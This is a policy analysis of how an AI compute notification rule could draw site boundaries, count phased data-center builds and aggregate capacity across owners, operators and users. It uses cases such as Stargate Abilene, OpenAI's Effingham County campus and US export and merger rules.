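The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors more information and wider access, relies less on who operates each installation. The government draws the boundary of a "site" around each nuclear facility, and must include installations "co-located" with the facility for "the provision or use of essential services". If the first data hall were the facility, its cooling plant and substation would be part of the site whoever owned them. The second hall would arguably be part of the site too if it used the same services.

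This approach suits a campus with several owners, but the party making the declaration draws the boundary. As a check on that, the Protocol requires the government to supply a map of the site and a general description of each building on it. The IAEA may also ask about places outside the site that it considers functionally related to activities on the site. A data-center authority could adopt both checks by requiring a map with each notice and keeping the right to ask about neighboring buildings. However, the Protocol has no size threshold for a site, so its definition has only been used to decide what inspectors learn about and where they may go, not whether a total exceeds a threshold.

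US air-pollution law already applies to data centers because of their diesel generators, and it combines emissions from some nearby sources. Under the Clean Air Act's permit rules, emissions count together if the sources are on "contiguous or adjacent properties", are under common control, and belong to the same industrial grouping. A company with generators at two adjacent data halls would therefore add their emissions together, while two independent companies with one hall each would count theirs separately, however close the halls were.

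The control element can also prevent a landlord and its tenants from being counted together. In a 2018 letter about a landfill and a neighbouring gas-processing company, the EPA tied common control to the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. A landlord who owns the ground under both halls but can't tell the tenants how to run their generators would probably not control them under that test. The tenants' emissions would then be counted separately, whereas Florida's colocation sentence would combine their electrical loads.

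Regulators and courts have also disagreed about what "adjacent" means. The EPA treated a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over about 43 square miles, as one source because they had the same owner and worked together. In *Summit Petroleum v EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning and held that adjacency depends on physical nearness, whatever the functional connection. In the solar case involving Drayton Manor Farms, the English High Court treated functional interdependence as decisive for farms that were already neighbours. A drafter should therefore specify a distance if the rule depends on nearness, or list the shared equipment that counts if it depends on shared function.

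In the chemical, accident and air-pollution rules, the site boundary depends partly on who is in charge. This was reasonable because a factory's operator is the person who can prevent an accident or produce the records. Under an AI notification rule, nobody could draw the boundary until they had worked out which company controls what, and corporate structures are harder to see than buildings. It is safer to fix the physical boundary first, add up all the computing capacity inside it, and then use ownership to bring in capacity from outside or to decide who files the notice.

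### The European Union's 500 kW rule

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators to report on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand. Its definition of a data center covers "a structure or a group of structures" for housing and operating computer systems. A company that runs two neighboring 300 kW halls together may therefore have to report them as one 600 kW data center. The definition sets no maximum distance between structures and no ownership test, so it doesn't settle whether halls with two operators can form a group.

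That omission matters little for large AI sites because the threshold is so low. A 30 MW hall is 60 times the threshold and must be reported even if it counts as a site on its own. For a campus with two such halls, the boundary only determines whether the register shows one 60 MW entry or two 30 MW entries, and officials can add the two together if each entry gives an exact location.

An AI authority could require a short notice from every hall above, say, 5 MW and calculate campus totals itself. Inspections and other heavier duties would apply only to campuses above 50 MW. More companies would have to file notices, and the authority would need staff to process them. But a badly drawn site boundary would then cause an error in the authority's totals, which it could correct, rather than leave a large campus unreported.

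### Neighbours who have nothing to do with the project

The main objection to counting whole campuses is that it would cover people with no part in the project. A company that keeps medical records on 1 MW of rented computers would become part of a 60 MW site because of what its fellow tenants do. An independent 45 MW hall would be exempt until an unrelated company built 10 MW next door. Competitors on the same campus might also have to disclose their capacity to each other to learn whether the total exceeds the threshold.

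How serious this is depends on what the duty requires. Duke's proposal would have required a large load customer to sign a 20-year contract, put up financial security, and pay for at least 75 to 85% of its contracted capacity whether or not it used the power. Imposing such terms on the records company because of its neighbours would be hard to defend, but a notice giving an address, a size and a contact person is a much smaller burden.

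The authority can also count a tenant's load without requiring the tenant to report. If whoever runs the entire facility must report, as under California's AB 1577, the records company has nothing to file. Where a campus has no common operator, each owner can send its own figures to the authority, which adds them up in confidence. No owner, including that of the 45 MW hall, then needs to know how much capacity its neighbours have or are building.

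Pennsylvania's model tariff instead applies to a single customer at 50 MW and to several "closely located" customers at a combined 100 MW. Two neighbouring 30 MW halls held by unrelated customers would not be covered, but four would, because they total 120 MW. The higher limit for groups exempts small clusters of unrelated customers, but it also makes the tariff easier to avoid by splitting a project. Two 45 MW halls, totalling 90 MW, would be covered if one customer held both but not if two customers held one each. The authority would have to find out whether the customers are really independent to know which limit applies. Pennsylvania's regulator intended the tariff as broad guidance and let utilities apply it to customers below 50 MW, so utilities have some room to deal with such cases.

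Very small tenants should stay in the site's total even if they have no duty to report. Under Seveso III, an operator may leave a substance out of the sum if the amount is no more than 2% of its threshold and is placed where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. With a 50 MW threshold, a similar 2% rule would exempt tenants of up to 1 MW, including the records company. But fifty tenants of 1 MW each make 50 MW, and they could all be renting their computers to the same AI company.

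The rule can also count halls on one campus together unless their owners show that they are independent, with evidence of separate power, networks and customers. The burden of proof falls on the owners because they have those records and the inspector usually doesn't. Owners who meet it should be exempt from the heavier duties that depend on the campus total. The authority should still keep their halls on its map, because independent neighbours can later merge, sell to one another or rent to the same customer.

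## Counting a project that is built in phases

Once a drafter has defined the boundary of a campus, an inspector knows which buildings to add together, but some of them may not exist yet. Suppose the threshold is 100 MW and a developer plans five halls of 40 MW each, applying for a building permit for one hall every two years from 2027. The finished campus will have 200 MW, but each application covers only 40 MW. Whether and when the developer must give notice depends on which other halls the rule adds to the one in the application.

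### Four ways to count

The rule can count each phase alone, keep a running total for the site, add up only the phases from a recent period, or count the full planned build-out from the first phase. The table applies these methods to the five halls, with permits either two or three years apart. It assumes that notice is due with the permit application and that the recent period is five years.

| Counting method | Notice due if permits are two years apart | Notice due if permits are three years apart | Documents that prove the figure | How it fails |
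|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each phase alone | Never | Never | Permit and electrical design for one hall | Misses a campus of medium-sized halls |
| Running total on the site | 2031, with the third hall | 2033, with the third hall | Permits and meter readings for every hall | Notice comes when much of the campus is running |
| Additions within five years | 2031, with the third hall | Never | The same, plus a date for each hall | Slow expansion drops out of the count |
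| Full planned build-out | 2027, with the first hall | 2027, with the first hall | Master plan, land purchases, grid contract | The developer never builds the plan, or keeps it vague |

Counting each phase alone is the easiest method to enforce, but it would miss many real campuses. Georgia reviews large developments before local governments approve them, and its threshold for data centers is 500,000 square feet, or 300,000 in urban and suburban Atlanta, according to The Current GA's *Georgia board approves new review process for large data centers* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported on two campuses planned in the state. Project West, filed before Georgia adopted those figures, was to have six buildings of 252,000 square feet each, and Project Sail was to have 13 of 378,000 square feet each. None of these 19 buildings reaches 500,000 square feet, but a running total would pass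 that size at each campus's second building. Both developers declared the whole campus at the outset, so nothing suggests that they chose the building sizes to avoid a review.

With a running total, the authority eventually learns of every campus that passes the threshold, even one that grows over twenty years, but it may learn late. In the example, the developer applies for the third hall in 2031, when 80 MW may already be running. No notice was due earlier because a site of that size is exempt, but the authority has lost four years in which it could have arranged access and asked for meters or a room for inspectors before the halls were built. If the developer had planned only three halls, the notice would come with the last one. If the rule counted a hall only once it had power, the authority would learn of a 120 MW campus on the day it began operating at that size.

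A running total can also seem harsh on old sites. A data center that has used 95 MW since 2015 would cross the threshold by adding 6 MW, and its owner might reasonably object to a heavy obligation for such a small extension.

Counting only recent additions would spare that owner but miss slow projects. With permits three years apart, no five-year period contains more than two of the example's halls, so the count stays at 80 MW while the campus grows to 200 MW. This can happen without any intent to avoid the rule. The CSRA Regional Commission's *DRI 3084 Review Packet* lists five phases for Greenpoint, a housing and commercial development in Georgia, at five-year intervals ending in 2045. Phase II was to start four years and nine months after phase I, and phase III five years and four months after phase II. A five-year count based on start dates would add phases I and II together but not phases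 II and III.

The drafter must also specify which date the count uses. A hall permitted in 2027 and first powered in 2029 would drop out of a five-year count in 2032 if the count starts from the permit date, or in 2034 if it starts from the date of first power.

Counting the full build-out gives the earliest notice, but it includes capacity that may never exist. A University of Georgia study from December 2025 cited 63 active data centers in the state, 35 under construction and 249 announced, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A register that mixed announced projects with finished ones could greatly overstate the state's computing capacity. The authority should record planned, permitted and running capacity separately, and let developers reduce or withdraw their plans.

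Vague plans are harder to deal with. When a Google development partner filed for the next phase of a campus in LaGrange, Georgia, in July 2026, it gave no completion date because it was building speculatively, in response to demand. That may well be honest, but a developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could give the same answer about a project's final size.

### When the developer declares no overall plan

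The Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *Developments of Regional Impact*, a 2025 working draft of the state's review rules, combines several of these methods. Applicants must submit all phases at the start. If a developer seeks approval for smaller phases one at a time, the regional commission considers whether there is a master plan, or whether anyone has sought approval for the whole project. If the commission cannot establish in advance that the project has several phases, it adds each new phase to the approved phases built in the past five years. Once the total reaches the threshold, the developer must submit the new phase, the completed phases and any unfinished parts.

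Searching for a master plan disadvantages developers who wrote one compared with those who avoided writing anything down. The draft handles a similar problem better when a building's future tenants are unknown, because the commission then applies the threshold for the most intensive type of development that local land-use rules allow. A data-center authority could likewise count the largest capacity that the grid contract or substation can support until the developer commits to a lower figure.

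Land area can also indicate future size, since a developer who plans to expand has a reason to secure enough land early. The draft would require a review of any data center covering more than 200 acres, even if its floor area were below 500,000 square feet. Project West was to cover 513 acres, so a filing for its first building could have triggered a review if the developer had included the whole site.

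A running total would be a better fallback for AI notification than the five-year sum, at least where the duty is only to file a short notice. That would be a small burden for an old site with a small extension.

### What the Effingham County filing disclosed

OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, shows what an authority can learn from a first-phase filing. OpenAI announced the campus, called Project Camellia, on 22 July 2026, and a county planner submitted the state review form the same day. The form describes four data-center buildings covering about 101 acres and names Octans GA LLC as the developer, according to The Current GA's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County* (2026). The county's industrial development authority owns the land.

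The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes the four buildings as a first phase totaling 4.4 million square feet. That equals 101 acres, so the acreage on the form is probably floor space. The whole site covers 1,400 acres.

The county left the form's questions about water, energy supply and environmental effects blank, according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026), so an inspector who had only the form could not have applied a threshold in megawatts (MW). OpenAI gave the power figure in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), saying it was contracting for 3.2 gigawatts (GW), or 3,200 MW, which Georgia Power would deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032.

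Other campuses give a rough idea of how much of that power the first four buildings will use. Project West was to use up to 600 MW in 1.5 million square feet, or 400 watts per square foot. Stillwater, a campus planned south of Atlanta, would use 1.2 GW in 3.5 million square feet, or about 340 watts per square foot. At those densities, 4.4 million square feet would use between 1.5 and 1.8 GW, roughly half the power OpenAI is contracting for.

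OpenAI may only intend to pack its computers more densely, but there are other signs of later phases. The Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* reports that company officials expect permanent jobs to rise from about 400 to as many as 1,000 as OpenAI completes additional phases. An OpenAI vice president also said the project would probably cost more than $30 billion in the end, compared with the $20 billion committed so far.

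In August, Georgia's Public Service Commission approved the contract for 3,200 MW, but the public cannot read any of it because the text is treated as a trade secret, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*. By October, the site plan had six data-center buildings, as Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026) shows. The two extra buildings could belong to a later phase, or OpenAI could have divided the same floor area differently. A notice that gave the planned megawatts of each building would show which is true.

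The power contract is probably the best evidence of the project's planned full size. OpenAI agreed to pay for all the infrastructure needed to serve the campus, so it had a reason not to ask for far more power than it expected to use. A notification authority would need a legal right to read such contracts, including the date when each block of power becomes available.

The filing came at least 17 months before the first power delivery, early enough to be useful. The public had heard nothing before then, although OpenAI had first contacted the development authority in autumn 2025. A nondisclosure agreement prevented officials from discussing the project, according to the Statesboro Herald's *How OpenAI project moved forward without public input*. The site also needed no zoning change, which would have required a government review (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *OpenAI in Georgia*, 2026).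 If the law had required a confidential notice when OpenAI made its written offer to the county, an authority would have known about a month sooner.

Construction had not begun by November, when the county approved the site plan. More approvals were still to come, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026).

### How environmental law treats divided projects

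Environmental agencies have long had to decide whether to assess a large project as a whole or piece by piece. The European Union's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires governments to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects. For many kinds of project, each government may set its own size thresholds.

In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the EU Court of Justice ruled against several Irish thresholds, including one of 50 hectares for peat extraction. Ireland had not prevented developers from being able to avoid environmental assessment by splitting their projects. It had also ignored the combined effect of many small projects. No peat project had undergone an assessment, even though industrial extraction was steadily destroying valuable bogs.

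The court applied similar reasoning to a railway in *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01) in 2004. Spain had not assessed work on about 13 kilometres of the line between Valencia and Tarragona. The court treated this section as part of a long-distance line, because otherwise a government could avoid assessing any such line by dividing it into short sections.

Neither ruling depended on proof that someone had split a project to avoid the directive. That is useful for a notification rule, since projects are often built in phases for ordinary reasons. But the Irish case concerned the combined effects of separate projects as well as the splitting of single ones. A drafter who only wants to count the phases of one campus together needs a narrower test than "combined effects", which could also include unrelated projects nearby.

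California's Environmental Quality Act comes closer to such a test. It requires agencies to review the whole of a project, and courts call reviewing its parts separately "piecemealing". In *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v Regents of the University of California* (1988), the university planned to move research laboratories into a building of about 354,000 square feet. Only about 100,000 square feet were available at first, and its environmental report covered only that part.

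The California Supreme Court found the report inadequate. An agency must analyse a future expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project and is likely to change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects. For a data center, a power contract for five halls would be strong evidence that the later four are foreseeable when the developer applies for the first. Spare land alone would be weaker evidence, because the developer may not have decided what to do with it.

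Compute Forecast's opinion article *California’s 330 MW Fight Questions Compute’s Breakneck Expansion* (2026) describes a 2026 dispute over how to define a 330 MW data center project in Imperial County, California. Officials had treated the data center as a set of largely mechanical approvals and relied on an older environmental review. In a tentative ruling, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt found that the grading, electrical facilities, water systems, road changes and related works all served one data center, and called for a full review. If the ruling stands, it will support counting a substation and cooling plant as part of the data center they serve. It is less relevant to projects built in phases, such as whether a notice filed in 2027 should include a hall planned for 2035.

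### Keeping a notice up to date

An accurate build-out figure can soon become outdated. In April 2026, officials in Irwin County, Georgia, filed plans for Project Arrowhead, a campus of 4.2 million square feet on five tracts of land. The campus includes the site of an earlier data-center proposal and extends farther east, according to WWALS, a river conservation group. Under Georgia's draft rules, a regional commission may reopen comment on a project that has grown substantially. The draft sets no percentage for substantial growth, so the commission has to judge each case.

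A fixed percentage would give developers a clearer duty. Suppose they must send an update when planned capacity rises by 10% or more. They should measure the rise from the capacity in their last notification. If they measured it from the latest version of the plan, a 200 MW project could grow by 9% three times, to 259 MW, without an update. If they measured it from the notified 200 MW, the second increase would bring the total rise to 19% and make an update due.

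Regular reporting dates are another option. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly notices under a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify the department if they were acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a networked cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do so within six months. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice due on 15 April would have covered activities planned until 15 October.

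For a plan made well in advance, this gives between three and six months' warning. A company that expected to acquire a cluster on 14 October would have to include it in the April notice. If it expected the cluster on 16 October, the July notice would be the first to cover it. But a company that decided in late July to acquire a cluster in early October would not have to report it until 15 October, after it had acquired the cluster.

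After the first notice, the department would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would also have 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. If the company gave only three months' notice, the department might receive the details less than two months before the company acquired the cluster.

A six-month planning window is also too short for a campus. A notice filed for Project Camellia in July 2026 would have covered plans only up to January 2027, although Georgia Power is due to deliver the last of the electricity in 2032. The proposal also doesn't define "developing" a cluster. If development starts with construction, the authority could learn of the cluster before work on the building begins, but if it starts with the installation of chips, the building may already be complete.

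It would be better for the developer of a phased project to state the full build-out with the first permit application, then confirm or correct it every quarter, with more detail on the phases due next. The developer should also report cancelled phases in these updates, so that the register does not fill up with abandoned plans.

The Commerce proposal would require a company that has reported an activity to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it has nothing new to report before it could stop filing. This would let the authority distinguish a company that had stopped expanding from one that had forgotten to report. But seven quarters is 21 months, less than the two years between permits in the example. For a phased campus, the confirmations should continue until the developer has finished the build-out or formally abandoned it.

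## Counting across owners, operators, tenants and users

A site boundary and a rule for phases let an authority total the capacity in one place. The authority must also know whose capacity it is, to decide who files the notice and whether to add it to capacity the same party has elsewhere. On a large AI campus, several companies could reasonably call the facility theirs.

### Who holds what at Abilene

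The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings where OpenAI trains and runs its models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an entry in the research institute's directory of AI data centers, estimates that the campus reached 824 MW of IT power in November 2026, with chips equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s.

Lancium, an energy company, owns the land. Under its partnership with Crusoe, a developer, Lancium also secures the grid connection and manages the campus's energy, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center (Crusoe, 2026). Lancium is a portfolio company of the investment firm Blackstone, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has also invested in Lancium, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA to Advance Gigawatt-Scale AI Factory* (2026).

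The plan for who would own the buildings changed early on. In July 2024, Crusoe planned to own the data center (Crusoe (2024)). By October, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl had agreed to sponsor the first two buildings with Primary Digital Infrastructure, while Crusoe would still design, build and operate them (Crusoe (2024)). In May 2025, the three firms began the second phase of a $15 billion joint venture, which added six more buildings (Crusoe (2025)).

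The joint venture leased the whole campus to one tenant. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) identifies the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler", meaning a very large cloud company. A press report quoted by the technology writer Siegler identifies the tenant as Oracle, which agreed to lease the site for 15 years.

Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips as well. This fits Oracle's usual practice. Its *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* says that most of its capital spending goes on equipment, while leases cover land, buildings and power. OpenAI buys the computing as a cloud service. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* says that Oracle delivers the racks and OpenAI runs training on them. The company called Stargate had not invested in the site when the report that Siegler quotes was published.

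In March 2026 Crusoe (2026) announced two more buildings next door for Microsoft, each with 336 MW of IT power. They are also on Lancium's land. OpenAI had considered expanding its own campus but decided to put the capacity elsewhere, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion after OpenAI backs* (2026).

The table shows how much of the finished site each party would have if the rule counted capacity at that party's layer. It assumes that Crusoe will operate Microsoft's buildings as it does the other eight.

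| Layer | Party | IT power at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | 1,496 MW |
| Operation of the buildings | Crusoe | 1,496 MW |
| Ownership of the first eight buildings | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital | 824 MW |
| Lease and chips in those eight | Oracle | 824 MW |
| Use of the computing in those eight | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Use of the computing in the other two | Microsoft | 672 MW |

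This campus would exceed a 100 MW threshold whichever layer the rule counted by, because each of the first eight buildings alone has 103 MW. On a campus with the same structure but a tenth of the capacity in each building, OpenAI would use 82 MW and Microsoft 67 MW, and Oracle would also fall below the threshold. But Lancium and Crusoe would each have 150 MW, so a notice would be due only if the rule counted by landowner or operator, or added up the whole site regardless of who held it.

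The developers, chip owner and user at Abilene also have different sets of sites elsewhere. Crusoe and Lancium are building a 1,000 MW campus in Childress, Texas, for a large technology company they have not named. Oracle's other Stargate sites have other developers, such as Vantage in Shackelford County, Texas, according to Oracle (2025). OpenAI will use those sites and two others where the Japanese investment company SoftBank is due to own the hardware, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* (2026). An authority that added up capacity by chip owner would therefore divide OpenAI's computing between Oracle and SoftBank.

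### When two holdings belong to one party

The simplest test is whether the same legal entity holds both facilities. A clerk can apply it by comparing names and registration numbers. It would miss many ordinary projects, because developers often set up a separate company for each building.

A parent test instead applies to whoever controls those companies. US merger law has used one for decades. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before large acquisitions, and the lowest deal value that can require a notice is $133.9 million in 2026. Officials attribute each party's holdings to its "ultimate parent entity", the person or company at the top of the chain of control. Control of a corporation means holding at least 50% of the voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. For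 a partnership or limited liability company, it means a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the business is dissolved.

If two subsidiaries of one parent each buy $70 million of shares in the same target, the parent is acquiring $140 million and the deal is above the threshold. In the same way, if two subsidiaries each held a 60 MW data center, their parent would be counted as holding 120 MW. The authority needs a group ownership chart, which most companies already keep for tax and accounting.

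The parent test gives odd results for joint ventures. A venture that two companies own equally has two ultimate parents, so its capacity counts towards both. If three companies own a third each, none controls it, so its capacity counts towards none of them. Investment funds, such as the two Blackstone funds among Lancium's backers, cause a similar problem because each fund may be its own ultimate parent even if one firm manages them all. US merger forms partly deal with this by including questions about "associates", which include other funds under the same management.

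Lowering the ownership percentage would catch more joint ventures, but it would also count companies that act independently as one party. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, and the two are neighbours at Abilene. Under a 25% test they would be one party with 1,496 MW, although WTOP News describes them as increasingly pursuing AI separately. Under a 50% test they would be two parties, which describes their relationship better. A test of actual control can deal with the cases the 50% test misses.

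Such a test needs to specify which decisions matter. At Abilene, Crusoe operates the buildings, Oracle runs the cloud service and OpenAI uses it to train models, so each directs something. US air-pollution officials look for power over decisions that affect compliance with pollution rules. For AI oversight, the closest equivalent is power over which computing jobs run on the chips. By that standard, OpenAI probably controls the first eight buildings, within the limits of its contract with Oracle. An inspector would have to read the contract to be sure, and should look at who can make the decision now. For example, a lender that could take over the building after a default doesn't direct anything while the borrower is paying.

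Companies can also pursue one project together without any of them controlling the others. US share-ownership law addresses a similar problem. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it. When two or more investors act together to acquire, hold, vote or sell the shares, the law treats them as one person, called a group. Three funds with 2% each have nothing to disclose if they act separately, but must report their combined 6% if they agree to vote together. The agreement need not be in writing, and a court can infer it from the investors' conduct.

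A test for whether companies are acting together has to define their shared purpose narrowly. Lancium, Crusoe, Blue Owl and Oracle all cooperated to get the Abilene campus built, and Crusoe also cooperates with Microsoft, so a rule that treated every supplier as part of a group could end up combining much of the industry. A drafter could limit the test to companies that agree to make their computing available for one customer or one model. Oracle and SoftBank would then be candidates for a group with OpenAI, but the landowner and the lender would not.

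Proving such an agreement takes time, and it may be easier to ask who uses the computing. Under an end-user test, an authority adds up all the capacity that one company uses, whoever owns the chips. This is the only one of these tests that lets the authority combine OpenAI's computing at Abilene and at the two SoftBank sites without having to show control or joint action.

A notification rule should define "end user" as the company that decides which training and other jobs run on the chips. Otherwise, the term could include the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. If a cloud company rents chips to a reseller, which rents them to an AI developer, the developer is the end user. The cloud company may not know the developer's name, so the reseller has to pass it on.

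Users also change more often than buildings do. Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* (2026) describes continually moving capacity between customers. In one quarter, 59 customers had contracts for 35,000 chips up for renewal, and 49% of those customers renewed, for 92% of the chips. About 30 customers therefore left, but they gave up at most 2,800 chips, an average of about 93 each. At least in that quarter, the customers who left were mostly too small to matter for a large threshold. An authority could count on one set date each quarter and include only contracts that last at least a month and cover, say, 1,000 or more H100-equivalents.

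The ultimate parent and the end user seem to be the best two tests to use together when adding up facilities in different places. A notice would be due if the total under either test passed the threshold. The parent test works before anyone has signed up a customer, and the user test covers computing that a company rents. It is harder to prove that companies are acting together, so that test is better kept for disputed cases.

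### Counting everything a company has

The drafter could ignore location and count all of a company's computing capacity together. Splitting a project among sites would then not change the total. A company with forty 5 MW sites would have 200 MW and would have to give notice under a 100 MW threshold, even if every site were in a different state.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted by recipient in this way. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for smaller quantities and trusted companies. One exception allowed exporters to send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single "ultimate consignee", the final recipient abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. In H100s:

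26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700

The count included everything the recipient received under the exception in a calendar year, regardless of which exporters and intermediaries had handled it. No single exporter could know that total, so the recipient had to certify that it had not reached the limit. It also had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once it reached the limit.

Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 3,200,000 TPP or more, equal to about 202 H100s. This threshold applied to each shipment, not to the running total, so a supplier could have delivered 200 H100s a month for eight months without advance notice. Those 1,600 chips would have been nearly the whole annual allowance. BIS would still have learned of the deliveries from the recipient's certification, due within 30 days of an export.

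Companies with a parent in certain countries could not use this exception, but Hogan Lovells describes no rule for adding together deliveries to several subsidiaries of one parent. If each subsidiary counted as its own consignee, a group with ten of them could have received 17,000 H100s in a year. The allowance also reset every January, so a recipient that used it in full for five years would have had 8,500 H100s without exceeding the limit. An annual count of deliveries is therefore a poor substitute for a count of the chips a company has.

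The rule counted the largest companies differently. A company could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build data centers in most of the world. If it had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 other listed places, it could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside those 19 places, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. For this authorisation, the total did include parents and subsidiaries, so a group with 400,000 H100-equivalents could have had up to 100,000 of them outside the listed places and up to 28,000 in any one country there.

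Anyone checking such a percentage must know the company's holdings everywhere. The limits also rise as the company grows, so doubling its capacity at home would let it put more chips abroad. That may suit an export policy, but a notification threshold should be a fixed quantity.

Companies with this authorisation also had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, the operator needed its own authorisation. The rule combined a company-wide count with a notice for each site and a check on any separate operator, which is roughly what a notification authority would want.

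Nobody found out how well the counting worked, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

A more basic problem with a company-wide threshold is that a very large firm would pass it once and then stay above it permanently. Oracle, for example, delivered more than 1,200 MW to customers in its 2026 financial year and expected to deliver nearly 1,000 MW in the following quarter, so a 100 MW threshold would trigger only one notification. To learn more, the authority would have to require a list of sites, updated whenever the company added a set amount of capacity. At one update per 100 MW, Oracle would have filed about ten in that quarter.

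The drafter must also decide what it means for a company to "have" chips. Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance for their chips, and others buy the chips and supply them to Oracle. Hardware under these two arrangements accounts for $75 billion of its large AI contracts, according to Oracle (2026). Chips that a customer supplies may still belong to the customer, in which case a count of what Oracle owns would miss them, but a count of what it operates would include them. It would be safest to count chips that a company owns, operates or can use under a long contract, and to record which of the three applies.

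### The missing subsidiaries in the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reporting rule of September 2024 shows how easily a drafter can leave out part of a corporate group. It covered US companies and their foreign branches, but Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) notes that it made "no mention of subsidiaries".

A branch is part of the company, while a subsidiary is a separate legal entity that the company owns. Suppose a US company has 110,000 H100s in Ireland, enough to pass the proposal's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The company would have had to report them if they belonged to an Irish branch. If they belonged to an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary would not be a US company, and it is unclear whether its parent would have "come into possession" of the chips. A US subsidiary would have had to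 report the chips itself. But if two US subsidiaries each owned 55,000 H100s in one cluster, neither would have reached the threshold, and the proposal had no stated rule for adding their chips together.

A one-sentence rule would close most of this gap by requiring a company to count the chips of every entity it controls, directly or indirectly, as its own. The rule would also need a definition of control, and the 50% test from merger law would be an adequate starting point.

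The proposal also didn't make clear which company had to report a large cluster, since acquiring, developing or possessing one each triggered the duty. At Abilene, Oracle acquired the chips, and Crusoe developed the buildings and arguably the cluster as well. OpenAI used the computing, but it isn't obvious that renting a cluster through a cloud service amounts to possessing it. So Oracle and Crusoe could both have had to report the same cluster, while OpenAI, which decides what to train, might not have. OpenAI would still have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, which the proposal covered separately.

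### Names on permits

An inspector applying a parent test will probably start with permit applications, where the names are often unfamiliar because construction projects commonly use separately named project companies. OpenAI's campus in Effingham County, for instance, appeared on the state form under Octans GA LLC.

In 2026 Reuters investigated power plants that developers are building to serve single data centers, and found that some developers had used shell companies or signed non-disclosure agreements with local governments. In one case, Meta's 800-acre data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, was called "Project Accordion" for nearly two years, and Liames LLC, a Meta subsidiary, made the filings. Will Power LLC, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Williams, owns the site's gas plant, and the plant's paperwork listed Liames as the customer. Meta did not comment on why it had used the name.

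A search of the permit records for "Meta" could have missed both the data center and its power plant. Comparing the two applicants would have shown two unrelated companies, because Meta and Williams are separate groups. Only the customer's name on the power plant's paperwork connected the plant to the data center, and another record was needed to connect Liames to Meta.

Shared names can also mislead. Crusoe's name could appear on permits for all ten buildings at Abilene, although two different companies will use the computing. An authority should treat names as leads and require every applicant to state its own ultimate parent and that of its main customer, and to correct the statement when either changes.

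Beneficial ownership laws are of limited use here because they are meant mainly to expose money laundering, and so require companies to disclose the individuals who ultimately own or control them. The US Corporate Transparency Act defines a beneficial owner as someone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. It exempted listed companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries, so Liames would probably never have had to file. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States. A notification rule needs its own duty to disclose ownership up to the parent company, but not the parent's shareholders.

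Companies have fair reasons to object to publication. A landowner who learns that Meta is the buyer may raise the price, and competitors could see where a company is expanding. Meta told Reuters that confidentiality agreements are standard when companies choose sites and do not stop its partners from engaging with the public. Residents near the Ohio plant learned of it late, and the draft air permit became public only after construction had started. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with local governments, which suggests a large developer can do without them.

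Most of the commercial objections are to publication, and a notification rule can work without publication. The authority could receive the names in confidence and publish the location, size and operator once construction begins. It could keep customers' names confidential for longer, since these are often the most sensitive. The EU Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2022, when it struck down general public access to registers of beneficial owners but left the authorities' access in place. That case concerned the privacy of individuals, so it supports this compromise only by analogy.

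Confidential filing has a drawback too, because neighbours, journalists and rival companies can't correct false statements they never see. Reuters found the link between Liames and Meta partly because it had access to regulatory filings. The authority would have to make up for the lost scrutiny with its own checks, such as comparing the stated customer with the grid contract.

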